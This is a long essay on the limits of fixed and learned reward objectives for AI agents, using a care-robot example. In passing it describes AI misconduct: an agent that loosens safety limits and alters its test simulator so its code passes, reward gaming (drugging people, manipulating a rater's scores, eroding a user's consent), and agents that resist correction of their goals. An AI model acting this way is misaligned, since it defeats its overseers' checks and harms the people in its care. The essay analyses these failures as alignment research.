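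Adding one bit of memory to the robot's state, to record which side it chose first, fixes this. The reward is then 1 for each later placement on that side and 0 for any other. With γ = 0.9, "always left" and "always right" each earn 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while each mixed policy earns about 4.3. The reward is Markov again because the remembered side is part of the current state. *Reward Machines* (2020) generalises this approach with a small automaton that tracks past events and bases the reward on its own memory state. Ordinary learning methods still work if the agent can see that state.

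### Promises

At four o'clock, the robot is making the man tea. If it promised him that morning to take him into the garden at four, it should be doing that instead. If it made no promise, tea is better because it is cold out. The promise reverses the ranking of what comes later, which temporal γ-indifference forbids.

A full enough description of the present often includes the past, because the past leaves traces. The man may remember the promise, for example, and be disappointed if it is broken. But if he has forgotten, most people would think that the promise still stands, and only the past distinguishes the two afternoons unless the robot keeps a record. With a record, a penalty for an overdue promise is an ordinary Markov term. Earlier consent and gratitude work the same way. So does a reward that the agent gets only the first time something becomes true, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning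 with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) discusses. Such a reward could reflect that it is honest to tell the man his brother has died, but cruel to tell him again every morning because he has forgotten.

Some values require more memory than others. A reward machine has finitely many memory states, so it can't count without limit. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest memory that lets an agent evaluate history-dependent preferences step by step. It merges two histories if they have led to the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every future plan, and they remain equivalent after any shared next step. Promises might require only a short list of outstanding commitments, while other values could require nearly the whole history.

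### Several objectives at once

LeCun's intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of terms. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only in this way. If J₁ to Jₖ are the expected totals for k objectives, the reward can reproduce only the rankings of policies given by w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ for some fixed weights.

Suppose the man's sister moves in, and the robot can spend its day in one of three ways. The first plan gives him 10 units of help and her none, the second does the reverse, and the third gives each of them 4. Anyone who cares most about the worse-off person will choose the third. But a weighted sum of their help, with positive weights w₁ and w₂, never ranks the third plan highest. That would require 4w₁ + 4w₂ to exceed both 10w₁ and 10w₂, and adding these two requirements gives 8(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ +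 w₂), which is impossible when the weights are positive.

Designers can avoid this problem by changing what the terms measure. Shi and Knox's method also produces a linear sum, and it relies on the input features for nonlinearity. If the robot keeps a record of how much help each person has had, a single term can give a reward equal to the smaller of the two totals at the end of the day. The equal plan then scores 4 and the others score 0.

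Memory alone doesn't cover fairness about chances. Suppose the car has one seat, and it would be equally good for either of them to have it. Many people think tossing a coin is better than simply giving the seat to one of them. Under the independence condition, the toss can't be better, since its expected utility is the average of two equal numbers. The usual answer is to count the toss as part of the history, so that getting the seat by a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it because the robot decided. This works, but the history must then record how the robot made its decisions as well as what happened to people.

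Limits on risk are harder to express as a single sum of rewards than multiple drives are. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that having many drives is no problem, because a state can carry information that changes their weights. But a goal such as gathering food while keeping the risk to survival below a limit caps a probability, whereas an expected sum applies a penalty to each unit of risk. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on expected totals can violate both the independence and continuity axioms.

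A strict priority, such as "safety first, then everything else", also violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that two numbers are enough in this case. The agent compares plans by their chance of staying safe, and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. A single sum can approximate this with a large penalty for unsafe outcomes. If the robot loses a million points for an injury and gains one for a hot meal, it will accept up to a one-in-a-million chance of injury per meal. That may be closer to what people want than the strict version, under which the robot wouldn't cook if cooking raised the risk by any amount.

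The pair of numbers is still a fixed objective that people could write by hand. The theorems limit what a single Markov sum can express, and such a sum is only one form that a fixed, hand-written objective could take.

### Attitudes to risk and time

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a claim by David Silver, Richard Sutton and others that a single reward can represent aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate settle much of this dispute for Markov rewards. A cautious person may prefer a sure 5 units to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a utility function that flattens as the amount grows, such as the square root. The sure 5 units then score √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But under the same function, someone who already has 100 units should take the gamble, which scores 10.27 against 10.25 for the sure 5 units.

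The right choice thus depends on what the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward can't take into account. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all histories alike, their totals differ only by rescaling and shifting, so a Markov reward can't express any of the standard cautious utilities of the total. A reward that can also depend on the running total can express them, because the agent can then receive the change in the total's square root at each step.

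A reward function that combines objectives with different discount rates also needs memory (*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, 2023). If comfort has a discount factor of 0.9 and health 0.99, and both start with equal weight, health counts 2.6 times as much as comfort after ten steps. To stick to its original plan, the robot has to keep track of how much time has passed.

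### Keeping a way to the phone

Some instructions concern what could happen, such as Skalse and Abate's example that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. Similarly, a care robot might have to make sure that the man it looks after can always reach a phone. In a single flat whose layout they know, designers could penalise every state in which he can't. But no single Markov reward does this in every flat, because the same move may leave him a way through in one and trap him in another. Abel and colleagues also found tasks that a reward can express in each of several environments separately, but that no single reward can express in all of them.

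This matters for a fixed objective because its designers have to write it before they know where the robot will work. A design like LeCun's can avoid this problem if a cost term uses the world model to search for a route to the phone and penalizes the robot when it finds none. The formula stays fixed while its result varies with the flat, but the result is only as reliable as the learned model.

### Values without a common scale

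Completeness is harder to repair. Suppose the man must choose between staying at home, where he is free but may fall, and moving to a care home, where he would be safer but less free. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this to AI and concludes that there are no correct weights for a designer to find.

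The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes the claim that two options lack a common measure from the stronger claim that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Only the stronger claim contradicts completeness. The usual argument for it relies on a small improvement to one option. If home and a care home were exactly equally good, a slightly larger window in the care home would settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. No set of numbers can score the care home room higher with the larger window than without it and still give both versions the same score as home.

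One reply is that the robot must either help him pack or not, and a reward function can represent whatever ranking its choices imply. But a choice is weak evidence of a ranking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes that someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed the preference while deciding. Training data usually don't record the difference, because people who compare two answers must pick a winner and can't say that the two are incomparable, a limitation that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes.

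The reply has some force for an agent that must act. If neither option is better, the robot does nothing wrong by supporting either. The harm comes from false precision, because a robot that scores the two equally will push for the care home once the home becomes a pound a month cheaper.

The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects incomparability altogether. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argues that options can compare in more ways than philosophers usually suppose, and in later work she adds a fourth relation, "on a par", to better, worse and equal. If she is right, the options in a hard choice are comparable, but they still don't fit on one scale, because two numbers can only be greater, smaller or equal.

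Designers could instead keep several utility functions and treat one option as better only when all of them rank it higher. When the rankings conflict, the robot might ask the man. But asking is also an action that has drawbacks and affects his answer, so the objective would still need a rule for when to ask.

Pooling several people's preferences can also break transitivity. Suppose a family of three votes on home, a care home and moving in with the daughter, and majorities prefer home to the care home, the care home to the daughter's, and the daughter's to home. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that no single reward fits such a cycle, because the three differences in reward would all have to be positive but add up to zero. Each member's own preferences may still be consistent. The cycle comes from majority voting, and a different way of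 combining their views might avoid it.

### A reward for every policy

An objective that can use memory, several numbers and a world model can usually represent rich human values. The main exception is when options are genuinely incomparable, because then even a thoughtful person has no ranking for the objective to match.

It is also easy to show that a suitable reward exists for a single policy. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can make any policy optimal if the policy picks one definite action in each state. The reward is 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do, and 0 otherwise. If a perfectly considerate carer followed such a policy, this reward would represent it, but it would be useless to a designer, who would have to know what the carer would do in every situation before writing it. Since real agents seldom find the best policy, Skalse and Abate also want a reward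 to rank imperfect policies correctly, so that, for example, a clumsy but gentle robot scores above an efficient but rough one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly. Whether that rules out a hand-written objective depends on how many bits it takes to specify one that is safe, even if it doesn't capture the true reward exactly.

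## How much would have to be written down?

The usual measure of how much information an objective contains is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. A penalty for low battery fits in a few bytes. In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argues that nothing so short could express what people care about. He has in mind an AI that can't get more information from people once its designers finish it. He thinks its objective would need a large amount of data, and that any simple goal proposed as sufficient is almost certainly wrong.

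Yudkowsky starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom and adventure. Some of these seem to reduce to others. Freedom, for example, tends to make people happier. Yudkowsky argues that an AI designed only to maximize happiness might therefore protect freedom if it had few other options, but a powerful AI would find a more direct route, such as creating a great many brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer protect freedom.

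### Complex and fragile

One of the thesis's claims, intrinsic complexity, is that human values consist of many independent facts. Yudkowsky imagines a designer asking an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI offers a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each time, the designer has to add something that didn't follow from the earlier corrections. Yudkowsky compares writing out the full definition to writing a rule by hand that recognises cats in pictures, which he considers impossible. Software now recognises cats very well, but it learned to do so from examples.

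Incompressibility means that no clever principle would shorten this collection of facts. Yudkowsky argues for it by counting. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different strings of 1,000 bytes and only about 2⁷⁹²⁰ descriptions of 990 bytes or fewer, so fewer than one string in 10²⁴ can be shortened by even ten bytes. But that applies to strings picked at random. The same count would make the laws of motion look incompressible, although they fit on a page. Human values came from evolution and culture, and whatever evolution contributed had to fit in the genome.

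Fragility is about objectives that are nearly right. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example if the missing bytes required that a conscious person enjoy the good life. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives other cases. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not whether the discovery or love was real, would settle for the feeling.

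Yudkowsky holds that there is more than one value whose omission alone would ruin everything, not that omitting any value would. All his examples remove a whole dimension of value, so they don't show that giving a value slightly the wrong weight would do the same damage. They also involve a mind that pushes its objective to the limit and that nobody can stop. A care robot with no term for boredom might play an old man's favourite waltz over and over, but he could switch it off.

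Yudkowsky's most important claim, for both written and learned objectives, is that values, unlike factual reasoning, have no simple core. He argues that a few rules, such as "prefer simpler hypotheses" and "prefer hypotheses that fit the evidence", cover an enormous range of factual questions, which is why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later work out general relativity. If ethics has nothing similar, an AI that handles a hundred varied moral problems well may still fail on the next one. He offers the claim mainly as an intuition and admits that settling it would require a worked-out theory of what makes values correct.

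### What a kind person sees

Some philosophers reached a similar view without counting bytes. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that being kind takes more than being gentle with other people's feelings. The old man may be upset if the robot returns his sister's letters to her, but the letters are hers, and a kind person has to notice that her right to them matters more here than his feelings do. Kindness therefore requires a sense of fairness, and by the same argument it requires every other virtue. McDowell concludes that good people have one complex sensitivity, and that words such as "kind" and "fair" describe different ways it shows. If he is right, designers can't write separate terms for kindness and fairness and then add them up.

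He also denies that anyone could write this sensitivity down as rules. He argues that any code, however careful, will meet cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong", and that ranking people's concerns in advance would not help either. Someone who leaves a party to comfort a friend sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, but on another evening a different fact would matter more.

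McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to reject the idea that anyone who acts consistently must be following some rule, even if she can't state it. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008, and is sure he is carrying on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted the rule his teacher had in mind, so no finite stretch of behaviour proves which rule someone follows. We trust people to continue correctly because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, the lack of a formula in ethics doesn't show that moral judgements are inconsistent.

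This removes one reason for thinking that a formula must exist, but it doesn't prove that there is none. To argue that there is none, McDowell relies on Aristotle's view that even the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part, and on his own sense that a complete moral code is implausible. His argument also gives little support to learned objectives. The pupil who writes 1004 is a clear case of misgeneralisation. McDowell notes that children learn to handle new moral cases from a few examples and some surrounding talk. He credits this to a common human nature and a shared way of life, but a neural network may have neither.

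Jonathan Dancy takes the case against rules further with moral particularism. His main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, is that the same consideration can work differently in different contexts. For example, funniness is usually a reason to make a remark, but it may count for nothing if the remark would also be offensive, and for more than usual if the mood is too sombre. A fixed weight on funniness would therefore get some of these cases wrong.

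### Short lists and long tables

Defenders of moral principles accept much of this but reply that context can matter in ways that follow rules. For example, a program can include a rule that gives points for a funny remark only if the remark is inoffensive and the listeners are in the mood. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could not judge new cases as reliably as they do unless a finite number of considerations, and a finite number of factors that cancel them, worked in regular ways. Critics answer that people gain other kinds of knowledge without such principles, and that even wise people may fail in completely new situations.

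W. D. Ross gave the best-known short list of moral duties in 1930. He thought we have duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve ourselves and avoid doing harm. Each duty always counts, but another can outweigh it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross believed in principles for these separate duties but not for what to do overall, because he saw no use in exceptionless rules for that.

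Ross's list of seven duties can be short because its readers already know what gratitude is. Written as code, it would need a way to detect when each duty applies and a rule for resolving conflicts between them, and Ross declined to supply such a rule. Principles with built-in exceptions also rely on the reader's judgment. Richard Holton suggests reading "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong". Here "that's it" means that no other principle takes over, which someone still has to judge in each case.

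According to a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dancy argues that people can be predictable without principles, because we can generally rely on them to do what is right. That is reasonable for people, whom we know well, but designers want a fixed objective because they don't yet have such grounds for relying on the machine.

Both sides in this debate usually accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So some function maps every complete description of a situation to the right verdict. Philosophers don't count this function as a moral principle, because it might be a gigantic table of cases that explains nothing. But an objective only has to rank options correctly, not explain the ranking, so the question for a designer is how large the table would be.

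### A lower bound in bits

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, gives a theorem about how much would have to be written down. In its setup, a designer has preferences over outcomes, where an outcome is a whole course of events as the agent would observe it. A true reward function r* expresses these preferences by scoring every outcome between −1 and 1. Since r* is too complex to write exactly, the designer supplies a proxy r̂, without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

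The theorem measures the proxy's content by its mutual information with the true reward, I(r*; r̂), the number of bits that one reveals about the other. If the designer conveys the proxy in a fixed-length message, whether code or data, the message must be at least that many bits long.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorant agent. The first knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and stay there. The second is very capable but maximises an arbitrary reward function. It is much worse, because it may rearrange the world to pursue something meaningless. Let V̄ be the second agent's expected true reward and σ̄ its standard deviation. The designer sets a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and the first agent's expected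 true reward. An expected true reward below V† counts as catastrophic.

The last ingredient is attainability, the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring about a given outcome. Average this over all the environments the agent might face, and let p be the highest average for any outcome. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ q) / p, with q = V̄ + σ̄/2 and

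D(a ‖ q) = a log₂(a/q) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability a is from one that lands heads with probability q. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution and are independent of what the environment makes possible.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose every outcome is either good or bad, few are good, and all are divided at random into 1/p piles. The agent will be able to reach only one pile, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that pile with the highest proxy score. A random choice would seldom be good, so the designer must provide enough information to make the top-scoring outcome good with probability V†. That takes at least D bits per pile on average. Because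 the rewards are independent, information about one pile doesn't help with another, so the total is at least D/p bits.

Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan. The designer has to list several safe outcomes in order, because any one of them may be impossible. If the first is sitting with the man on his balcony, for example, his flat may not have one. On average, the agent has to go through 1/p outcomes to find one it can reach.

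### Working out the size

With a threshold of 0.5 and q = 0.01, the divergence is 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, q = 0.01 means about one outcome in 2,700 is good. The rest depends on what is attainable.

| Highest expected attainability (p) | Least information needed | File size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 bits | Under a byte |
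| One in a thousand | 2,330 bits | 290 bytes |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |

A small team of programmers could write 290 kilobytes of text, which is around 50,000 words. The largest software projects run to hundreds of megabytes, though nobody could check an objective of that length by reading it. These sizes are also minimums, so an objective shorter than the bound can't reach the threshold, but a longer one may still be wrong.

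Marklund and colleagues give far larger figures. In their example, an agent maintains a company's software, and an outcome is the full record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes.

The table already includes the millions and billions, through p. The terabytes would have to come from D, which grows very slowly as q shrinks. With the threshold still at 0.5, lowering q from 0.01 to one in a million raises D only from 2.33 bits to about 9. For D to reach one terabyte (8 trillion bits), q would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

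Fully describing one particular outcome may take terabytes, but the number of bits needed to pick out some good outcome depends only on how rare good outcomes are. If one in a hundred is good, that is about seven bits. If any possible string of data counts as an outcome, good outcomes could be rare enough to require terabytes, because nearly all such strings are static. But a designer doesn't have to rule out static, since no real environment would produce it. The theorem cannot account for this, because it assumes that an outcome's value is independent of whether the agent could attain it. Good outcomes may still be rare among those that could actually happen, but the paper does not estimate how rare.

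### Porridge and soup

The assumption of independent rewards matters even more. Under it, an agent that learns it is bad to hide a crushed tablet in porridge learns nothing about hiding one in soup. To address this, Marklund and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, but p becomes the highest average chance of reaching any outcome in a group.

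They argue that this hardly changes the bound. Their argument covers deterministic environments and assumes that the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable. That is about right for porridge and soup, since a kitchen that has one usually has the other. Moral concepts group outcomes much more broadly. "He agreed, and nobody deceived him" describes good outcomes in almost every flat, and the robot could almost always bring some of them about. For a group like that, p is close to 1, and the bound falls to a few bits.

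The objective could still be long, because the second version treats the groups as already known. A designer would still have to define agreement and deception, and the theorem doesn't include the length of those definitions. How much has to be written down therefore depends on whether good outcomes fall into a few broad groups that someone can describe, which is close to Yudkowsky's question of whether values have a simple core. The theorem shows how much must be written down if they don't, but it assumes that they don't rather than proving it.

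### Which objectives the theorem covers

The theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes. An agent trained to imitate people has an objective that scores its actions, so the bound doesn't apply. Nor does it apply to a rule that forbids a certain command to the robot's motors regardless of the outcome. LeCun's cost module scores predicted states, so the theorem applies to most of it. Designers have a good reason to accept the risk, because scoring outcomes lets them reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

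The proof holds however the proxy was produced, whether from code, a network trained on human choices, written principles or a mixture of these. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could patch either fault after seeing it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance. A learned reward with too little information about people's preferences would have the same weakness.

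The theorem therefore gives no reason to learn objectives instead of writing them. Learning makes the bits easier to collect, but the answer to an "A or B?" question carries at most one bit, so people would have to answer at least 2.3 million such questions to supply 2.3 million bits. A demonstration or a written text can carry far more.

The theorem is a stronger argument against settling the objective in advance. In the simple case with piles, the designer has to describe 1/p piles only because nobody yet knows which one the agent will face. Once that is known, a few bits about that pile may be enough. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent should keep learning what people want while it works, by asking them and observing their reactions. Most of the information would then be unnecessary, but the objective would no longer be fixed.

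### Limiting the agent instead

A designer can also keep a small objective and limit the agent. In a result that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, the agent no longer looks for the best policy. It starts from a uniform choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward, and then shifts towards those with higher proxy scores. Its chance of choosing policy π is proportional to

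exp(λ × expected proxy reward of π),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the proxy has no influence, and as λ grows the agent comes closer to simply maximising it. The theorem states that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better expected result than the starting policies do. The only condition is that these policies sometimes differ in their true value. The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true reward plus noise, and shows that the first small step away from λ = 0 is an improvement on average.

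A calculation shows why the amount of pressure, λ, matters. Suppose the care robot chooses among about a million daily routines. Half have a true value of 0.6, half have a true value of 0.4, and the proxy scores them correctly. One more routine is worthless, but a flaw in the proxy gives it a score of 10. A random choice is worth 0.5 on average. At λ = 0.5 the expected value rises to 0.505, and at λ = 1 it is still 0.503. At λ = 2 the robot picks the worthless routine more than 99% of the time, and the expected value drops to 0.003.

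The theorem guarantees that a safe and useful level of pressure exists, but not that the benefit is large or that anyone can find the right level. Developers already limit pressure by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping training early. A fixed cost function could be helpful in the robot's first year but dangerous in its third, once its planner has improved.

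### The trouble with closing the list

*The Specification Trap*, by Austin Spizzirri, argues that no fixed statement of values, however long, can be enough for a highly capable, autonomous system. The argument draws on Isaiah Berlin's point that some values have no common measure, and on David Hume's observation that facts alone never establish what ought to be done. Records of what people choose don't show whether they chose out of conviction, habit or confusion. The argument also draws on the philosophical idea that a system in wide use changes the world its values were written for.

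Spizzirri's best example of such a change involves consent. Designers might define consent as explicit approval. An assistant then becomes part of a user's daily life and wins his trust, partly because trusting users are easier to help. He now approves things he would once have refused. The assistant has his explicit approval every time, but may have undermined the independence that made his approval worth having.

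Spizzirri argues that the known remedies interfere with one another. More data about people's choices might narrow Hume's gap, but if values conflict, the data will contain the conflicts. Keeping several objectives side by side preserves the conflicts, but the meaning of the objectives changes as the system changes the world. New data might track those changes, but people will still express their choices in the old concepts. Regular retraining doesn't solve the problem either, in his view, because each round only replaces one fixed target with another.

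Hume's gap between facts and values is the weakest part of this case against a hand-written objective. Designers who write a penalty for deceiving the old man are stating a value directly. They may be wrong, but they haven't derived the value from facts, which is the step Hume warned about. The gap is a bigger problem for learned objectives, which start from records of behaviour.

The consent example is stronger, but Spizzirri overstates it when he calls this kind of consent a new ethical category. People knew long before computers that someone can win another person's trust to get their agreement, and courts set aside contracts and wills for undue influence. The existing concept of consent already covered the case, and "explicit approval" was a poor definition of it. That still counts against short written definitions, but it doesn't show that every fixed objective must fail. One that used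 a fuller concept of consent might have handled the assistant correctly, and Spizzirri grants that he hasn't ruled out a fixed approach nobody has thought of yet.

He also limits the claim in two ways that matter for the care robot. He writes that a fixed specification is often adequate for a system that has a narrow task and that people monitor from outside. And he calls a system closed only if both its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective are fixed. LeCun's cost module isn't fully closed in this sense, because its formula is fixed but takes input from learned parts, and changes in those parts can change what the formula in effect rewards.

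Spizzirri proposes an open specification instead, in which the system keeps revising its objective and its concepts through contact with people. He admits that its values might move away from human ones, that someone might manipulate them, and that checking such a system would be at least as hard as checking a fixed one. He expects these risks to be manageable because people could watch the system develop and step in when it goes wrong, much as psychologists do with a child's moral development. But McDowell thought children learn so well from so few examples because they share a human nature with their teachers. A machine that picks up its values from an old man's reactions may lack most of that background, and its values could drift in the way LeCun wanted to prevent by fixing the cost module.

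## What goes wrong when part of the objective is learned?

A designer might train a network to recognise kindness and then freeze it, so that the concept is learned but the objective stays fixed afterwards. In his reply to LeCun, Byrnes works through such a plan step by step, as a guess at how LeCun might get a cost module to score joy and pain in nearby humans.

### A learned kindness score

The robot first records video and sound while it does something simple, such as flailing at random. People hired online answer five questions about each frame on a scale from 1 to 10. The designers combine the answers into a weighted average and train a neural network to predict that average from any frame. They freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost module, next to the terms for pain and curiosity. People wrote the questions and chose the weights, but the trained network produces the score.

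Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips. The delirious people keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. The table compares this scene with a quiet afternoon in which the old man reads in his armchair and the care robot tidies up. Byrnes puts every rating for the drugged people at the end of the scale. The ratings for the quiet afternoon are invented but plausible.

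| Question | Effect on score | Drugged and grateful | Quiet afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the robot interacting with people? | Raises it | 10 | 2 |
| Are people nearby feeling joy? | Raises it | 10 | 5 |
| Is the robot in people's company? | Raises it | 10 | 10 |
| Is someone praising it? | Raises it | 10 | 1 |
| Is someone in pain? | Lowers it | 1 | 1 |
| Total, with equal weights | | 39 | 17 |

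Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect a better outcome. He doesn't claim that this robot would inevitably buy heroin, since plenty of people know that heroin feels good and make no effort to get any.

The network may be working perfectly here, since the people really are praising the robot and aren't in pain. The fault is in the questions, none of which covers whether anyone agreed to the drip. This is ordinary specification gaming, and a sixth question about consent would help if raters could judge consent from a video frame. A learned score can therefore have the same gaps as the questions it is based on, which is a separate problem from misgeneralisation.

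### The detector and the critic

Even with better questions, the design relies on two learned parts working in situations unlike those in training. The detector is trained on the labelled frames but has to score everything the robot later sees or imagines. If the old man has a stroke and half his face droops, a network that learned to recognise joy from healthy faces may misread him for the rest of his life.

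The critic has to use recorded costs to estimate the costs of plans the robot has never tried. Suppose the man has always been cheerful when a neighbour visited. The critic may learn that visitors lead to low costs, and so predict a low cost for inviting forty of them. The detector might score his exhaustion correctly once the flat is full, but by then the robot has carried out the plan.

An error in either the detector or the critic is enough to cause harm. If the detector is faulty, even a perfect critic will steer the system by wrong scores, and a critic that wrongly predicts where a plan will lead can cause harm even when the detector is perfect.

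Planning makes both problems worse because the planner searches for low predicted costs and will find them wherever the learned parts make mistakes. In Byrnes's example, an AI learns that films of happy people raise its kindness score, starts editing films, and finds that certain odd textures raise the score even more. The critic can similarly misjudge unusual plans. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising anything unfamiliar, but the obvious versions would also stop the AI from learning new things.

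### Why some people never try cigarettes

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes uses his own avoidance of cigarettes to show how a learned value function can override a reward. Nicotine would be rewarding if he tried it, but he doesn't want to become addicted and has learned to expect a bad future for smokers. He therefore never tries it, and the reward never changes that expectation. Some people go further and alter the reward itself, such as people with a drinking problem who take disulfiram, a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant.

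The same thing can happen in LeCun's design, because the planner minimises the sum of the fixed cost and the critic's estimate. If an hour of some activity has a fixed cost of −5, which is pleasant, and the critic adds 20 for the consequences, the total is 15 and the robot avoids the activity. The fixed formula hasn't changed, but the critic's estimate outweighs it. By avoiding the activity, the robot also misses the experience it would need to correct the critic.

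Whether this is good depends on whether the critic is right. The robot behaves well when it avoids sedating the man because of what might follow, but if it avoids phoning the nurse because her first few visits went badly, it may never find out that later visits would have helped.

Byrnes expects capable agents to protect their current goals by default. He imagines a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. The man would refuse because his campaign would suffer. Byrnes adds that such resistance isn't inevitable, since people often welcome the ways their desires change as they get older. But if he is right about the default, designers can't assume that an advanced agent will let them keep correcting its learned parts.

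### Freezing or updating

Byrnes describes a brain-like AI as having two learning processes. One learns facts about the world, and the other uses the reward to adjust what the AI wants. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's wants match the reward function, including its mistakes. An obvious remedy is to stop the second process at some point while the AI keeps learning facts.

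In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls the resulting choice "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". "Visceral reactions" is his term for snap judgements of things as good or bad, which the AI learns from some source of labels. If the AI keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what people intended. If it stops, its old judgements lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

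Freezing a pain detector can fail if the perception system that feeds it keeps training. As a reader of Byrnes's reply pointed out, LeCun's cost module probably receives the robot's internal description of a scene instead of raw video. Suppose this description contains two numbers, z₁ for pain and z₂ for physical effort, and the frozen detector reads z₁. If further training swaps the two numbers and the world model adjusts to match, the robot predicts events as well as before, so nothing in its training discourages the swap. But the detector now reports pain when the man climbs the stairs and none when he breaks his hip.

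More generally, a simple detector computes a weighted sum w·z of the numbers in the description z. If training changes the description to Rz, where R is an invertible matrix, the world model can undo the change without losing information. But the frozen detector now computes w·Rz, which usually differs from w·z. Byrnes raised the same difficulty in a comment, saying he was confused about how an immutable module could work when its inputs keep changing.

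Designers could freeze a copy of the old perception system along with the detector. The detector could then still score what the camera sees, but the planner also needs scores for imagined scenes, which exist only in the world model's current format. The world model would have to turn each imagined scene back into video for the old system, or someone would have to refit the detector.

Refitting the detector doesn't help when the concept itself changes. Suppose an early version of the robot has a single category for calm people, which its detector scores as good, and a later version distinguishes contentment from sedation. Converting the old detector to the new format can't determine which of the new categories the designers had in mind, so they have to decide again. Byrnes calls such changes ontological shifts.

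Updating avoids that problem but depends on the labels staying accurate. Say the man's daughter rates a few video clips every week. At first, her ratings reflect how he is doing. After a year, the robot has learned that she gives higher ratings when he is shaved and facing the window, so it shaves him and turns him toward the window. Every update has made the detector better at predicting her ratings but worse at measuring his wellbeing.

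Byrnes thinks stopping all updates on a set date is too crude. He also doubts that standard remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay, would help. Those remedies keep a network from learning chance patterns in its training data, whereas here the agent accurately learns a faulty reward. He sees more promise in updating only in certain situations, much as he thinks human brains keep their detectors for other people tied to inborn signals.

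### The value drift dilemma

Byrnes describes a related dilemma about the values themselves. If designers don't lock in a value such as "torture is bad", they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding, but locking it in rules out future moral growth and produces a brittle system. He finds both options unacceptable, and says he went back and forth between them until he began to suspect that there was no good solution.

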